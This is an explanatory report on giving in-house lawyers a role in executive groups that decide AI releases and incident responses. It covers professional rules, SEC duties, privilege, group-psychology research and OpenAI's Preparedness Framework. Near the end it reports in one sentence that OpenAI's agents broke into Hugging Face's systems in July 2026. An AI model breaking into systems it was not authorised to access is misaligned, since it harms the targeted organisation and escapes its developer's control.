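# Legal advisers in the executive groups that decide on AI releases and incidents

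## What it means to give a lawyer a place in the decision group

Companies that develop advanced AI leave most choices about a model to engineers, but release decisions and incident response usually go to a handful of executives. A release decision is the choice to deploy a model, restrict it to certain users, delay it or withhold it. Incident response is what the company does after a system causes harm or nearly does, including containing the damage, finding out what happened, and notifying authorities, customers and the public. The decision group is the few people who make these decisions, or who settle them in practice before a formal vote. The general counsel, a company's chief in-house lawyer (sometimes called the chief legal officer), may belong to that group, may answer its questions from outside, or may learn afterwards what it decided.

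A release raises legal questions that test results cannot settle. If someone uses the model to cause harm, can the victims sue the developer, and does it count against the developer if its own tests had revealed the risk? Does a statute require the company to publish or file a safety document before launch? Has the company publicly promised to run certain tests first? American consumer protection law prohibits companies from deceiving customers, so breaking a voluntary safety commitment can have legal consequences even if no AI statute required the commitment.

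During an incident, the group faces the same questions with less time to answer them. Some notification laws set deadlines in days or hours. Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, American courts expect it to preserve the relevant evidence, which may include logs that an engineer would otherwise overwrite while repairing the system. A hasty public statement is also evidence, and a plaintiff's lawyer may question the executives about it years later.

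### Four arrangements

Companies can involve a lawyer in these decisions by asking for advice when they want it, giving the lawyer a seat in the discussion, requiring the lawyer's sign-off, or appointing a lawyer who also holds a business or policy post. These arrangements are listed in order of how much formal control they give the lawyer over the outcome, from least to most. A hypothetical meeting shows how each would work.

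On Monday, an AI company's chief executive and its heads of research, product and security meet to decide whether to launch a new model on Wednesday. A competitor will launch on Thursday. The new model finds exploitable flaws in network software far more often than its predecessor did. Under a policy on the company's website, outside testers must finish evaluating any model with such abilities before the company releases it, and they are half done.

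If the general counsel only gives advice on request, she is not in the room when the group decides. That morning, the head of product emailed her to ask whether the terms of use forbid customers to attack other people's networks, and she correctly replied that they do, but the question hardly mattered. Nobody asked her about the published policy, because the head of product had forgotten it and the head of security assumed that somebody else was dealing with it. The group launches without her advice on the policy.

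A lawyer with a seat in the decision group is an embedded adviser, who takes part in the deliberation from the start. If the head of security mentions that an evaluation is unfinished, the lawyer can point out that the company told the public it would wait, and ask what the testers have found so far. She can also ask questions that aren't strictly legal, such as whether a few vetted customers could use the model until the testers finish. The chief executive can still decide to launch.

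Sign-off removes that possibility, at least on paper, since the release cannot proceed until she approves it. She refuses, and by four o'clock the chief executive has proposed rewriting the policy to require only half an evaluation. If the company publishes the change honestly and no law forbids it, she may well have no legal objection left, even though the model is just as dangerous as before. Sign-off can also become a formality if the form reaches her on Tuesday night, after everyone else has approved the release.

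If the lawyer is also chief operating officer and responsible for the launch schedule, she has a share in the decision itself. When she tells the meeting that the company can accept the risk, her colleagues cannot tell whether she is giving a legal opinion or a commercial one, and she may not be sure either. This arrangement gives her the most power, but it could also be the weakest restraint because she would have to restrain herself.

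### Who the client is

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, its American lawyers remain subject to professional rules. The American Bar Association drafts model rules, which take effect only when a state adopts them, often with changes. Under Model Rule 1.13, reprinted in Matthews and Rossi's presentation materials, a lawyer who works for an organisation represents the organisation "acting through its duly authorized constituents". The client is therefore the company and not its chief executive, who is one of those constituents.

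A lawyer in the decision group represents the company, not the group's individual members, and this is clearest after something has gone wrong. In Matthews and Rossi's sample script for interviewing employees, the lawyer tells the employee that she represents the company and not him, that the confidentiality of the conversation belongs to the company alone, and that the company may later disclose what he says to a government agency. The same applies to an engineer who explains to the general counsel how a model caused damage, and to the chief executive. But an organisation can act only through people, and the person who usually gives the lawyer the client's instructions is often the person who can dismiss her.

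The lawyer at the invented meeting therefore has to work out what kind of objection she has. If she thinks the launch is unwise but lawful, the rules give her little basis for opposing it. The official comments in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* say that decisions about policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk", are not in themselves the lawyer's to make. The State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* uses nearly the same wording. Heminway, drawing on almost fifteen years in corporate practice, writes in *The Role of Business Counsel as Compliance Gatekeepers* (2016), "Clients decide and act." Both state bars allow a lawyer to take a matter to the board when she reasonably believes it is important enough, even if nobody is breaking the law, but she has no duty to do so. This leaves a large gap for AI, because where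 no law forbids the release of a dangerous model, releasing it is ordinarily a business decision that the lawyer must accept.

### Reporting up, and the narrow way out

The lawyer's position changes if the launch would be unlawful. Model Rule 1.13(b) requires her to act when she knows that someone in the organisation is violating, or intends to violate, either a legal duty owed to the organisation or a law in a way that might reasonably be imputed to it, and substantial injury to the organisation is likely. She must then refer the matter to higher authority, if necessary to the highest, ordinarily the board of directors, unless she reasonably believes that the organisation's interest does not require it. Under the North Carolina comments, asking the executive to reconsider may be enough if he has innocently misunderstood the law and accepts correction. If he persists, she must take the matter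 to someone above him.

Telling anyone outside the organisation is much harder. Model Rule 1.13(c) permits but does not require it when the board itself insists on a clear violation of law or fails to address one in time, and the lawyer reasonably believes that the violation is reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury. She may then reveal only what is needed to prevent that injury. The test covers harm to the company, not the public, though Model Rule 1.6 separately permits disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Paragraph (d) withdraws the permission in 1.13(c) from lawyers whom the organisation has engaged to investigate an alleged violation or defend against a claim, which after an AI incident could include most of the lawyers who know what happened.

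The rules on what a lawyer may disclose vary by jurisdiction, which matters to companies whose lawyers are mostly licensed in California. California requires lawyers to report problems up within the company but forbids them to reveal information protected by the state's confidentiality statute, which makes an exception for criminal acts likely to kill or seriously injure someone. If the board will not listen, the remedy given in the rule is resignation. The D.C. Bar notes that its version of Rule 1.13 does not widen the disclosures a lawyer may make.

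Lawyers for listed companies have further duties under Part 205, a set of rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), which sets out these rules, applies to lawyers who deal with the SEC for a company or advise on what its filings must contain. The rules cover companies with registered securities, companies that must file reports, and companies that have filed to sell shares to the public and are awaiting approval. A privately held AI developer can therefore stay outside Part 205 for years and come under it on the day it files to sell shares to the public. A laboratory that a listed company controls will usually be under it already.

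Part 205 sets a lower threshold than the ABA's "knows" standard. It applies once there is credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely. Material violations include breaches of securities law, material breaches of directors' and officers' duties to the company, and similar violations. The unfinished evaluation is not in itself a material violation, but it could become one if the company had told investors that it never releases such a model before the testers finish.

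The lawyer first reports the evidence at once to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer inquires, and either explains to the lawyer why there is no violation or takes all reasonable steps to make the company respond. If no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of outside directors, or the full board. She may skip the executives if reporting to them would be futile. A company can also set up a standing committee, made up largely of outside directors, to receive such reports, and a lawyer who reports to it has met her obligation. Junior lawyers generally satisfy the rule by telling their supervisor.

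A lawyer may disclose information to the SEC without the company's consent, but the harm at issue is always financial. She may disclose what she reasonably believes necessary to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, to prevent perjury or fraud on the Commission, or to repair the financial damage from a violation that her services helped bring about.

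This is awkward for a lawyer inside the decision group. Under Part 205, the general counsel receives the report and inquires into it. If she sat in the release meeting, and especially if she approved the release, she will be inquiring into a decision that was partly her own.

### Privilege, and the two hats

Privilege lets a client withhold from courts and regulators the confidential communications it made to obtain legal advice. The leading American case on companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), whose official summary Matthews and Rossi reprint. The general counsel of a drug manufacturer learned that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to officials. Lawyers sent questionnaires to the company's foreign managers and interviewed staff, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had limited privilege to the people who direct the company's response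 to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit, reasoning that lawyers need facts to give sound advice and that middle-level or junior employees often have those facts.

On that reasoning, an engineer's confidential account to the general counsel of how a model failed can be privileged. Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so emailing a test result to a lawyer does not shield the result from disclosure.

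Privilege does not protect business advice, even from a lawyer, and in-house lawyers give a great deal of it. The law firm HWG's *Avoiding Privilege Pitfalls* (2023) quotes a 2019 ruling in a case against BlackBerry, in which the court described the "two hats" that in-house lawyers wear and called for careful scrutiny of whether they were acting as legal or business advisers. The company has to prove that they were acting as legal advisers. Presnell, who writes on privilege for corporate lawyers, reports that most courts presume an employee's message to an in-house lawyer concerns business.

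*Is My In-House Message Privileged?* (Nangia and Powar, 2021) explains that when a message mixes legal and non-legal advice, the federal appeals court that covers California decides whether it is privileged by asking whether legal advice was its primary purpose. The Supreme Court took up a case that might have broadened this test, but dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding it. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper, that left most courts with the primary-purpose test, while the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asks only whether legal advice was a significant purpose.

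The risk of losing privilege is greater for an embedded adviser than for a lawyer who answers questions by email. Rosenthal (2024) points out in *In House Counsel and the Attorney Client Privilege* that the ABA's rules encourage lawyers to bring "moral, economic, social and political factors" into their advice. Yet if the general counsel writes a note warning that a lawful launch would be a mistake, a court may treat it as business advice and order the company to produce it. The risk increases when the lawyer also holds an operational post. Presnell, in *primary purpose test*, lists a decision in which a court took a narrow view of privilege because the general counsel also had an operational title. Privilege also affects how companies investigate incidents and how much they write down.

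### What to look for in an arrangement

Two companies can both give their general counsel a seat in the decision group and get very different results. Five design features may account for much of the difference: whom the lawyer reports to, when the lawyer joins the process, what facts the lawyer can see, what is recorded in writing, and how concerns can be escalated.

A lawyer's reporting line is the person or body that appoints, pays, assesses and can dismiss her. In *The Role of the Chief Legal Officer in Corporate Governance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the business-school academics Bird, Borochin and Knopf describe a conflict in the chief legal officer's role. She is a gatekeeper, someone who can prevent misconduct by withholding approval or cooperation, but she also belongs to the management team, and her pay may rise with the value of the firm. If she polices colleagues aggressively,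 she risks isolation from people she needs to work with, but she may let standards slide if she fits in comfortably. They raise the possibility of having the lawyer report to independent directors instead of the chief executive, but concede that this could damage trust among the senior managers.

A lawyer who hears the options on Monday can influence the decision before the form arrives on Tuesday night, when refusing means cancelling a launch that everyone else has already agreed to. The lawyer also needs access to the facts, which *Upjohn* recognised as necessary for sound legal advice. If a general counsel sees only the head of product's summary of the tests, their advice can be legally correct but rest on a mistaken picture of the model.

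A written record shows what the lawyer advised and why the group did or did not follow it. The SEC first proposed requiring lawyers and companies to document reports under Part 205, but it dropped the requirement, according to its *Final Rule*. A record allows a board to check the reasoning months later, but it also gives executives a motive to keep their doubts off paper.

If an executive will not listen, the lawyer can escalate the matter past that executive. Model Rule 1.13 gives her some protection when she does. If she reasonably believes the company dismissed her for reporting up, she must take the steps she thinks necessary to make sure the board learns of the dismissal. This protection is less useful if she has never spoken to a director without the chief executive present.

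### Constraint and decision quality

Whether it helps to have a lawyer in the room is really two questions, one about constraint and one about decision quality. Constraint means that advice stops or changes an unlawful or reckless choice. Roughly, a person is reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. Decision quality means that the group considers more of the relevant facts, options and consequences before it chooses. It depends on how the group deliberates, so a group can reason well and still get a bad outcome through bad luck.

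Executives do not always follow good legal advice. Heminway tells a story she calls apocryphal about a company whose lawyers wrote a clear policy against insider trading and explained it to the board. The day before the company announced a large financing, its chief executive phoned a friend with the news, "because she's a supportive friend". The friend bought shares, and both paid penalties. In Heminway's experience, most managers who disregard legal advice do not want to break the law. They may not understand the advice, may have little respect for it, or may be subject to ordinary biases of judgement. These are one practitioner's observations and do not establish how often legal advice fails in this way.

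Either of the two outcomes can also occur without the other. In the invented meeting, the general counsel with a seat may bring up the unfinished tests and the option of a limited release, and the group may still launch in full, better informed but no more restrained. If she has sign-off, she may block the launch over the wording of a web page without anyone asking what the model could do to a hospital's network. If the head of security stops writing down his worries because he knows a lawyer will read his notes, the group may break fewer laws but understand less about the model it is releasing.

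## Why a lawyer's presence might change a decision: theory and experiments

Abram Chayes was legal adviser to the US State Department during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and a small committee chose a naval blockade over air strikes. In a 1974 book, he argued that law had constrained that decision, supplied a justification for it, and organised the way the government carried it out.

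Chayes used "constraint" in a fairly weak sense. Bauer (2018), in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*, quotes his view that law limited the choice "substantively, but not decisively, and not directly". Chayes thought that even when a government breaks the law, it matters how far it goes, just as it matters whether a driver exceeds a speed limit by five miles an hour or by much more. Law can also help a government justify its decision. Legal reasons have to appeal to general criteria that other people accept, so the public tends to find them more persuasive than purely political ones. *Why we should see international law as a structure*, which summarises this part of his argument, adds accountability as a further function of law and says that law rarely constrains a decision outright.

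Organisation is the least obvious of the three. Kennedy's advisers wanted the blockade authorised by the Organization of American States, a regional body with its own voting rules. According to Just Security's *International Law was Key to Solving the Cold War’s Greatest Crisis*, this process slowed the American response and helped the United States gather regional support quickly once the members met.

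All three could affect the decision at the hypothetical meeting about Wednesday's launch. The group might choose a limited release because it departs less from the company's published policy than a full one would (constraint). Someone might have to explain in writing why half an evaluation is enough, and be unable to (justification). The policy might also require the company to hear from the outside testers before it decides, which would push the decision to Friday (organisation).

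Chayes's account is hard to test because almost any evidence fits it. If the advisers discuss law at all, the discussion takes up their time, affects their timetable and gives them something to say in public, so by Chayes's standard law has had an influence. Bauer, a former White House counsel, points out that this means "law cannot lose", and Chayes himself called the extent of the influence unknowable. Quigley (1976), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and International Law*, was harsher and thought Chayes had used careful wording to make a political decision and its political rationalisation sound legal.

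Bauer asks more testable questions about which lawyers were brought in and when, how independent they were, and what the group did with their advice. He finds that in the missile crisis, the lawyer who wrote the main legal opinion had less than a day to work it out, and started after the president had decided to act and narrowed the options. The same questions can be asked about a company, where a general counsel who only drafts the announcement can justify a launch but has little chance of constraining it.

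### The power to refuse

Gatekeeper theory starts from the problem that a company may be willing to risk a fine if it expects to make a great deal of money from misconduct. Its lawyer usually gains far less from the misconduct and could lose her licence, so a smaller threat may be enough to make her refuse to help. If the company needs her help, her refusal stops the plan. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold such people liable for misconduct they neither planned nor gained most from. His examples include lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people who lack permission to work.

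Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, applied the idea to strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits brought to burden an opponent rather than because the claim deserves to win. A court can try to punish these suits afterwards by testing either the claim's objective merit or the client's intent, but Gilson argued that both tests miss too many cases. A lawyer who declines to file the suit prevents the harm, and she may know things about the client's motives that a judge will never learn.

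Gilson thought lawyers were losing this power. Clients once depended on outside law firms whose work they could not easily judge, which gave a firm some room to refuse a client's request. Once companies employed in-house lawyers who could assess that work and compare firms, a firm that refused was more likely to lose the business to one that agreed. This change gave the in-house lawyer more influence, and she knows the company better than any outsider. But the company is her only client, so she would lose her job if she lost that client.

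The theory depends on two conditions that may not hold for an AI release. First, the lawyer must be able to stop the launch by refusing to approve it, which she can't do unless a law or the company's own rules require her approval. Second, she must have something to fear from approving it. Eckstein and Shapira write about the outside firms that companies hire to help them comply with the law. They observe that people expect a great deal of these firms but rarely hold them accountable when compliance fails. A general counsel who accepts a lawful but dangerous launch is in a similar position. Her reputation may suffer if it goes badly, but she is unlikely to lose her licence, because the professional rules treat the launch as the client's business decision.

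### Having to give reasons

A lawyer who cannot veto a decision may still change the discussion by asking the others to explain their reasoning. In *Deliberative Constitutionalism in the National Security Setting*, DeRosa and Regan (2018) argue that people who expect to justify a decision to others prepare for objections, and so examine it more thoroughly. Legal reasoning adds some discipline because it excludes certain arguments and requires close attention to the facts and to earlier cases. DeRosa and Regan think this matters most when decisions are secret, because the public and the courts cannot ask for reasons. AI companies also hold their release meetings in secret, so the argument may apply to them.

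Their model is the Lawyers Group, where senior lawyers from the American national security agencies try to agree on advice for the president. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the intelligence agencies and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. DeRosa knew the group well because she was legal adviser to the National Security Council from 2009 to 2011. The convenor cannot overrule anyone. If the group needs a fact, the lawyer whose agency is closest to it finds out. A lawyer who persists with a bad argument because it suits her agency loses credibility with people she will meet again. When a lawyer has to take unwelcome advice back to her agency, she can say that her peers agree with it.

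DeRosa and Regan contrast this with the Justice Department's 2002 opinions on the CIA's interrogation techniques. John Yoo, who wrote them, did not consult the State Department, which knew the torture convention, or the military's lawyers, who knew detention law. He worked most closely with the White House counsel and the vice president's counsel. When one of the opinions became public, many lawyers condemned its reasoning.

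This example supports having several lawyers more than it supports having a lawyer at all. Yoo and the counsel he worked with were lawyers who gave legal reasons. The process lacked people who had different knowledge, worked for a different employer and were likely to disagree. An AI company whose general counsel is the only lawyer in the room has legal reasoning without that disagreement. It could also invite the lawyers who handle product liability, security and regulation, but they would probably all report to the general counsel. DeRosa and Regan draw on DeRosa's experience and political theory to make a good case that the Lawyers Group could improve deliberation, but they do not measure whether it did.

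Psychology experiments have found that the effect of having to give reasons depends on timing and audience. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on controversial issues and told some of them that they would have to justify those views to somebody else. Participants who knew the other person's opinion moved towards it. Those who did not know it thought in more complex ways and considered objections in advance. Those who had already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they had said.

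So the general counsel should ask for reasons on Monday, before anyone has said they support a launch. If she asks on Tuesday night, she will probably get a better-written defence of the same decision. The finding about known audiences is also a problem for her, because if everyone knows the chief executive wants to launch, the people explaining their views to him, including the lawyer, can easily please him by supporting it.

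### When one value crowds out the others

Another argument for including lawyers concerns trade-offs. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic gave people a choice between two road-safety programmes. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of the people who had to choose picked the more expensive programme, which would save 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or roughly $614,000 per life.

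Other participants saw the same two programmes with one number missing, and had to fill in the number that would make them equally attractive. Very few gave answers implying that the extra lives were worth the extra $43 million. People seemed to weigh lives against money differently when working out an exchange rate than when choosing between the programmes.

When people find it hard to weigh one good thing against another, they tend to choose whichever option is best on the most important or most easily defended attribute. This is called the prominence effect. Delaney and Slovic suggest in *Countering the Prominence Effect* that it explains some decisions about war and genocide. Officials who sincerely value foreign lives may still choose national security almost every time, because security is easy to defend to Congress and the public. They may not notice that they have stopped weighing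 those lives against it. Delaney and Slovic offer this as a hypothesis, and results from a questionnaire about road deaths may not carry over to a meeting of the National Security Council.

In an AI company, the prominent value might be keeping up with a competitor. A rival's launch on Thursday is a clearer and more immediate concern than the possibility that some hospitals will be easier to attack next year. After a scandal, a different value could become prominent, and the group might delay a useful and fairly safe model because nobody wants to defend launching it.

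Delaney and Slovic think lawyers are well placed to correct this. Government lawyers attend decisions at every level, and the laws they know often record values that earlier governments adopted when they were not in the middle of a crisis. The authors recommend five steps:

- state exactly which person or organisation the advice is for
- set out the neglected interests separately in written advice
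- create a confidential panel where lawyers can discuss ethical concerns
- build office habits around the values behind the law, as well as its prohibitions
- redesign the meeting itself, for instance by having everyone write down a preferred option before anyone speaks

The last of these would be easy for a company to try. If the head of security has already written down "limited release", it is harder for him to claim later that he agreed with the chief executive from the start.

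Delaney and Slovic acknowledge that nobody can know the precise benefits without studying real national security decisions. They also doubt that many lawyers have the necessary training in psychology, and note that lawyers are subject to the same effect. If the lawyer and her client see the world in the same way, neither will correct the other. Delaney and Slovic also propose a dedicated advocate for humanitarian values, but everyone else may then leave those values to the advocate and think only about security, a problem that could also arise with lawyers.

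Another risk in a company is that legal liability becomes the prominent value. A lawyer will naturally ask "Could we be sued for this?", and asking it is easy to defend. But the largest harms from a model might fall on people who cannot sue, and the group could feel it had dealt with safety once it had dealt with its legal exposure.

### Working for one client

The main argument against embedding a lawyer in the group is that the group changes the lawyer more than the lawyer changes it. Sung Hui Kim, a law professor, argues in *The Banality of Fraud* (2005) that in-house lawyers fail to stop misconduct mostly because of ordinary pressures at work, and only rarely because they are corrupt. They tend to obey because they are employees, to adopt the client's point of view because they act for a client, and to conform because they work in a team.

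Donald Langevoort's *Getting (Too) Comfortable* (2012) examines how company culture affected the way in-house lawyers perceived risk before the 2008 financial crisis. A firm that takes large risks is likely to prefer lawyers who are comfortable with them, and lawyers who do well there learn to see those risks as their colleagues do. Such a lawyer may have no doubts to raise. Her presence could then do harm, because the others may take her calm as a sign that someone independent has checked the plan.

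Kim and Langevoort draw on psychology and on what is known about corporate scandals, and neither ran an experiment on lawyers. But two experiments test something close to the mechanism they describe. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (2012), Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin studied law students in a moot court competition, where students argue a mock appeal of an invented case. After arguing, the students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had been given. Their earlier opinions cannot explain this, because the competition assigned sides at random. Overconfident students also tended to write weaker briefs.

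These results may apply less to a general counsel, because the students' task was to win an argument and hers is to advise. But the two tasks are easy to mix up. A lawyer who spends an afternoon drafting the public case for a launch is doing much the same work as the students, and the group may ask her that evening whether the case is any good.

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All reviewed the same case files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

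The largest difference had an effect size (d) of 0.85, meaning that the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored the offender higher than about 80 per cent of the defence experts did. Other differences were smaller, particularly on a test that relied more on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions, and less on judgement.

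If that pattern holds in AI companies, a general counsel's loyalty probably won't change her answer much when the question is whether a statute requires the company to file a document before launch. It might change her answer a good deal when the question is whether the company has taken "reasonable" precautions, and release decisions involve many questions of that kind. The experts in the study had only a short relationship with the people paying them, whereas a general counsel has a salary, perhaps shares, and colleagues she has known for years. The experiment didn't measure how much those ties would add to the effect.

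### Disagreeing with the room

A lawyer who keeps her independence and sees the problem may still not speak up, and Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s show why. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines while several others, secretly working with him, gave the same wrong answer aloud. The real participants went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, although they could see the right one. When one other person answered correctly, they went along only about a quarter as often. This fits DeRosa and Regan's point about peers. A general counsel may find it much easier to object if the head of security has spoken up first, and vice versa.

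It also matters whether the others think the lawyer means her objection. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared real dissenters with devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the group. Participants who faced a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced a devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe what she was arguing.

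Companies sometimes describe the lawyer's job as asking the difficult questions. Nemeth's evidence suggests this may make the questions less effective. If everybody expects the general counsel to object, they can note her objection and carry on. She might have more effect if she supported most launches and plainly disliked the one under discussion.

The most encouraging experiments for embedding lawyers are about how groups share information. Psychologists call a problem a "hidden profile" when each member of a group knows something the others don't, and the group can find the best option only by combining what they know. In the invented launch, the head of security knows the tests are unfinished and the general counsel knows what the company promised the public, but neither fact looks decisive alone. Groups are bad at these problems because they spend their time on what everyone already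 knows. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose between four job candidates, with the information divided so that no member could identify the best one alone. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that initially disagreed did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and better still when one member already favoured the right candidate. Disagreement seemed to help mainly by making members discuss the case more intensively.

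This result is important for both outcomes tracked here because it means the lawyer need not be right about the launch to improve decision quality. If she honestly prefers a delay and says so early, the others may share facts they would have kept to themselves, and the group might then find a third option, such as release to a few vetted customers. But she has to arrive with a different preference. If she has already talked with the chief executive and come to agree with him, she still brings her knowledge, but not the disagreement that would prompt the others to share what they know.

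The participants in these group experiments had little at stake, and none could fire another. The hiring problem also had a correct answer, which a release decision may not have, even in hindsight. None of the experiments described here included practising in-house lawyers. Hugh and Sally Gunz gave Canadian corporate counsel written ethical dilemmas, but that kind of survey compares lawyers who already differ from one another, so it can't show how sitting in the decision group affects them.

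No published experiment appears to compare AI release groups with and without a lawyer. Such an experiment would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could give teams of managers the file for the invented launch, split the important facts among each team's members, randomly assign an in-house lawyer to half the teams, and vary whether the lawyer joins on Monday or on Tuesday night.

### A worked example with invented numbers

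Without such an experiment, simple arithmetic can at least show which parts of the arrangement matter. The numbers are invented and are not estimates for any company.

Suppose a company considers 100 releases, and 20 of them have a serious defect that everyone else has missed. The general counsel sees the full test results and spots 80 per cent of the defects, so she objects to 16 of the 20. She also objects wrongly to 10 per cent of the 80 sound releases, which is 8. The group acts on 90 per cent of her objections. It therefore stops about 14 defective releases (16 × 0.9 = 14.4), lets the other 6 or so go out, and holds up about 7 sound ones (8 × 0.9 = 7.2).

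Now suppose she sees only the head of product's summary and spots 40 per cent of the defects. She also has weak standing in the group, which heeds 30 per cent of what she says. The group then stops about 2 defective releases (20 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 2.4). Her title and seat are the same, but she prevents a sixth as many defective releases as before.

| What the lawyer sees | Her standing | Defective releases stopped | Sound releases held up |
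|---|---|---|---|
| Full results (spots 80%) | Strong (90% heeded) | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Summary (spots 40%) | Strong (90% heeded) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Full results (spots 80%) | Weak (30% heeded) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Summary (spots 40%) | Weak (30% heeded) | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Because the percentages multiply, raising one does little good if the other is very low. Sign-off raises the second percentage to 100 per cent, unless the executives rewrite the policy. With full results, it would stop 16 defective releases and hold up 8 sound ones. With only the summary, it would stop 8 of each.

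The two weaknesses can also make each other worse. The lawyer is correct in 16 of her 24 objections when she sees the full results, but in only 8 of 16 when she sees the summary. Executives who remember how often she has been wrong will have some reason to listen to her less, even though her poor record comes from the information they gave her.

In the first row of the table, the lawyer stops two defective releases for every sound one she delays, so her presence is worthwhile if releasing a seriously defective model does more than half as much harm as delaying a sound one. In the last row, the defective release has to do more harm than the delay. Either condition is easy to meet for a model that could help someone attack a hospital, but may not be for a minor update.

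Two of the assumptions probably overstate the lawyer's effect. The first is that nobody else would have caught the defects. If engineers would have found half of them before launch anyway, her contribution in the first row falls from about 14 to about 7. The second is that the group heeds her at the same rate whatever is at stake. Executives may easily accept her objections to small releases but find it much harder to accept one that lets a competitor launch first. If the most dangerous models are also the most commercially important, the group could heed 90 per cent of her objections and still ignore those about the most dangerous models.

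## What company policies and laws say about who decides

Most developers of advanced AI publish documents describing how they decide whether to release a model. Typically, a group of safety staff advises a senior executive, who makes the decision. Lawyers rarely appear in these documents, except where a company explains how it will comply with a particular law.

### OpenAI: from test result to release

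OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Suppose the invented company with the Wednesday launch followed this policy.

Before the launch, the company's engineers would run automated tests on the model. For each test, they would already have chosen a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. They would send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company.

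The group would then judge whether the model had crossed a threshold called High or a more serious one called Critical. A model is High for cybersecurity if, for example, it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them. If the test scores are inconclusive, the group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as having outside experts try to misuse the model.

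The invented model might well be rated High, in which case staff would write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or propose different conditions, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

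The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. The power to reverse it is most useful before Wednesday, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with it.

The advisory group has less power than its place in the process suggests. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The chief executive or his designee can also decide without the group. OpenAI says this is to make clear that the group cannot "filibuster". Its members therefore have the same problem as a general counsel who reports to the chief executive, but without a bar association's rules on when to go to the board.

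Under the policy, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but a plan to release one is not enough. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A lawyer would be good at holding the decision group to these conditions, but OpenAI has the advisory group oversee the policy and does not say whether any of that group's members are lawyers.

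### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The next month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said the attack was only part of the reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

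OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. The announcement still referred readers to the 2025 framework, which is hard to apply to such a model. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it does not specify them itself. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

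A lawyer advising on Astra would have to work out what counts as specifying a standard, who in the company can specify one, and whether "we expect" was a promise. These are ordinary questions for a lawyer, but the 2025 text leaves them to the advisory group and the chief executive.

*Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff in July, after the departure of Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety work. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launch decisions. If so, they would be involved before people had committed themselves, which is when Tetlock's experiments suggest that asking for reasons helps. But the people assessing the models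 would now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research.

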